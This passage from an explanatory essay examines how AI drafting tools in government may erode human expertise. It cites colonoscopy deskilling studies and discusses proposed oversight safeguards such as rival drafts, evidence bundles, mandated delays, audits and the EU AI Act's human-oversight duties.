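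The new members could also respond to a scandal. In 2000 they investigated the state's insurance commissioner, Charles Quackenbush, who had treated insurers leniently and whose advertisements those insurers then funded. He resigned. The investigation began when a resident called a committee to ask who was paying for the advertisements, which featured Quackenbush, and newspaper reports helped it progress. An inexperienced legislature can respond when someone alerts it to a problem like this, but no one will alert it to an option that was never in the budget.

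Lobbyists gained less than many people had predicted. They had to introduce themselves to sceptical new members every couple of years, according to *The Limits of Limits* in the Wilson Quarterly. Agencies did not have this problem. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Bureaucratic Influence in the American States*, Boushey and McGrath (2016) studied state regulations from 1990 to 2010 and found that agencies issued more rules as legislatures' expertise fell further behind theirs, even after allowing for the number of laws passed. The number of rules is a rough measure of influence, but the finding fits Weber's view of amateurs facing experts.

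Weak legislatures also borrow more of their text. Hansen, Jansa and Gray, in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, compared bills on 12 policies that spread across the states. Less professional legislatures copied more wording from states that had acted earlier, most likely because they couldn't afford enough staff. Hansen and Jansa's 2021 follow-up, *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures*, had a more hopeful result. Across 18 policies, poorly resourced legislatures rewrote complex bills about as much as well-resourced legislatures did. They seem to have saved their effort for the bills that needed it. Officials who sign simple AI drafts and rework difficult ones would be doing the same.

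### Doctors after the AI is switched off

Unlike term limits, which remove skilled people, AI might weaken the skills of people who stay. The best-known measurement of this effect comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish clinics that had started using such software. Before the clinics adopted it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After its use became routine, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it.

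Sánchez (2026) cautions in *Augmentation or erosion?* that studies of this kind don't establish how large or lasting the harm is. The Polish study compared two periods without a control group, so the patients or the clinics' workload might also have changed.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

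| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. These results are hard to reconcile with a fall as steep as the one in the Polish study, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The doctors averaged only about 134 colonoscopies with AI, so the trial can't rule out a slower decline. The less experienced doctors also learned little from using the software that helped them work without it.

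These studies are only loosely comparable to policy work. A doctor spots a growth in seconds, gets plenty of practice and can check the result in a laboratory, whereas an analyst may work on one safety rule for a year and never find out which option she missed. A ministry keeps no record of missed options, so it could lose the skill of finding them without noticing. The doctors in these studies had all trained before they used the software. A graduate who joins a ministry now may never write an options paper without AI, and these results don't show how well she could write one unaided.

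In the economic model of Acemoglu et al. (2026), very accurate AI erodes a community's shared knowledge. With better ways of pooling what people learn, that knowledge is less likely to collapse and everyone is better off. An agency could start by requiring its engineers to write down why they rejected each door standard, and keeping the notes where their successors will find them.

### Thinking first, and arguing back

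Several researchers have proposed safeguards for bodies that use AI to prepare decisions. None has published a test of them on real policy drafts, so the evidence comes from other settings.

The easiest safeguard is for staff to set out their own ideas before they ask a model anything. Boudreaux told RAND that he does this because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever the model gives him. At NHTSA, staff could spend an hour listing ways to prevent injuries in side collisions before they open the drafting system. This guards against anchoring and gives them a list to compare with the memo. If the list includes junctions and the memo doesn't, they can see the gap.

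Experiments give the habit some support. People who had first judged a set of faces themselves usually kept their answers when an AI disagreed. But the volunteers who played mayor also wrote a budget first, and still moved about 8% of the money in the chatbot's direction. The list also depends on who writes it, since a group of car engineers may not think of junctions. Teaching officials about AI's faults is no substitute. In a trial Sánchez describes, doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice.

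Niu would require a critique or opposing case alongside each important AI output, and would require officials to record how they decided between the two. Ascher, in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, similarly wants agencies to instruct models to raise serious objections before reaching a conclusion. Both measures counter sycophancy and the tendency to accept a single finished text. The second text takes almost no effort to produce, but someone has to spend time reading it.

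A rival draft won't help much if it has the same gaps as the first, so the second system needs a different question, different sources and preferably a different supplier. A small team drafting without AI would produce a better rival draft and stay in practice, but it would be much more expensive.

### Time to read and the means to amend

Niu also proposes a compulsory delay before high-stakes approvals. The software wouldn't let an official sign until she had asked for more evidence, inspected the sources or written down her reasons, so approval would take more effort. Niu expects private firms to resist anything that slows them down, and suggests that governments require the delay through regulation and their own purchasing rules.

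In the essay-writing experiment, people who took longer were less influenced by the assistant, though slower writers may simply be harder to sway. An official who wants to get around the delay can leave the draft unread for a week and ask the AI to write her reasons. Waiting can also do harm. If a new door standard would prevent ten deaths a month, delaying it by a month would result in ten more deaths.

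Extra time is most useful to people who can change the text. They need a rule that allows amendments and someone to draft them. The European Parliament and Council have both, and they rewrite much of what the Commission proposes. A town council would have to pay for a lawyer or share one with neighbouring councils. When several issues are at stake, amendments can also lead to voting cycles, in which every option loses a majority vote to some other option.

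Ascher's main rule is that an agency should produce no more AI text than its staff can properly review. Suppose an office has four reviewers who can each spend 25 hours a week on drafts, and a careful review takes 50 hours. They can handle two drafts a week. If the system delivers ten, each gets ten hours, a fifth of what it needs. Limiting the system to two drafts a week allows full reviews but gives up most of the speed that made it attractive.

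Ascher also wants agencies to match the review to the damage a mistake could do. The four reviewers might give 50 hours to the side-collision rule and divide the rest among minor corrections. Aghion and Tirole's model supports the general idea, since overload makes a principal sign without reading. The model doesn't show that reviewers who have enough time will use it, and Ascher accepts that they may still rubber-stamp.

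### Keeping a record of what the system left out

Niu proposes dealing with omissions by attaching an "evidence bundle" to every important output. It would list the documents the model read, those the search found but ranked too low, and passages cut for length. Each exclusion would have a short reason, such as "too old" or "duplicate". The junction study that ranked sixth for the question about doors would appear among the documents ranked too low. Ascher adds that reviewers should see the prompts, so they can see when an agency head has asked for arguments in favour of a weak standard.

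The bundle is more useful to an auditor reviewing a hundred memos than to an official reading one. If road studies make up 20% of the documents that searches find but only 2% of those the model reads, something in the system is filtering them out. An auditor can detect this without access to the model's inner workings.

A list of 500 rejected documents is easy to store but takes a long time to read, so an official may ignore it. The list also omits documents that the search missed or the collection lacked, as well as options that the model didn't generate. Officials who know that a court may see their prompts could start asking awkward questions on their own phones. To show the need for such records, Niu cites 2024 tests in which legal research tools made up material in 17% to 33% of answers. Those tests show that errors occur, but they don't show that a list of rejected sources would catch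 them.

### Keeping enough people who can do the work

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider requiring a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes decisions. In their terms, a rule might require a certain number of people in every decisive coalition. Such a rule would stop an agency from replacing everyone involved in a decision with AI systems, or from giving those systems enough votes to outweigh the people.

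The test wouldn't prevent control of the agenda unless it also covered drafting, since the committee of five that depends on an AI drafter would pass it easily. A better minimum would require that some majority can write and pass a new rule without the AI. One member with her own lawyer could ensure this, though the lawyer's salary will look wasteful in any year when the AI writes good drafts.

Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making. The Norwegian trial shows how an agency might do this. The agency could switch off the drafting system for a month, have staff prepare options for a few real decisions, and ask outside experts to compare the results with earlier work. Work would be slow that month and the papers might be worse, but the agency would learn whether it can still manage without the system. Repeating this every year would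 reveal any decline while some experienced staff were still there to train others.

### Audits, and who should run them

Boudreaux told RAND that he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model affects human decision-making. He would track how many kinds of task the AI handles, how often people override it and how much time they have to decide. The audits are meant to detect gradual changes that are not apparent from any single step.

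Decision time is as hard to interpret as an override rate. The 19 seconds that Consult's reviewers typically took could be enough for a two-line response but far too little for a long one. Once staff know the target, they can also leave files open longer than they need to or make trivial edits. Trends are harder to dismiss. If drafts grow longer every year while reviewers spend less time on each one, someone should find out why. Planted errors and randomly varied drafts would give stronger evidence, but staff would have to spend time on exercises.

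Niu's remaining proposal is that a team rewarded for fast, popular drafts shouldn't also decide whether they are safe to use. A separate office would decide, with the power to block a release, and Niu would judge its independence by its record of actually delaying or stopping releases. The supporting example is a widely used American health care program that ranked patients by their expected cost in order to find the sickest. It gave black patients too little priority because the health system had spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Outside researchers discovered this, which is some evidence for independent checks, although they were studying scores for individuals rather than policy advice.

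### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it.

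The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help judges interpret the law and systems meant to influence how people vote in elections or referendums, but not systems that draft laws and policies or advise legislators on a bill. It also covers an AI that assesses whether a mother qualifies for a benefit, but not one that drafts the eligibility rules. Even for listed uses, the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, provided they don't materially influence the outcome. A supplier who relies on this exemption has to assess that influence itself, and the SCHUFA judges recognised how strongly a preparatory score can affect a decision.

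The duty was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and government, doubts that such duties work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviews 41 policies that require human oversight and argues that people mostly can't do what is required of them. The policies may then make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who checks it, and blame that person when it fails.

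The Dutch school-board experiment is evidence against the strongest version of this argument, but its participants had written evaluations to compare with the algorithm's scores. An official who has only an AI memo is more like the people Green has in mind.

Green proposes that agencies justify a system before they use it. They would have to show that an algorithm suits the task and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public or its representatives would then review the case. The agency would bear the burden of proof, much as a drug company does under American law. The Transportation Department could gather part of the evidence in an afternoon by giving its reviewers a memo on side collisions with the junction study removed and counting how many ask about the roads.
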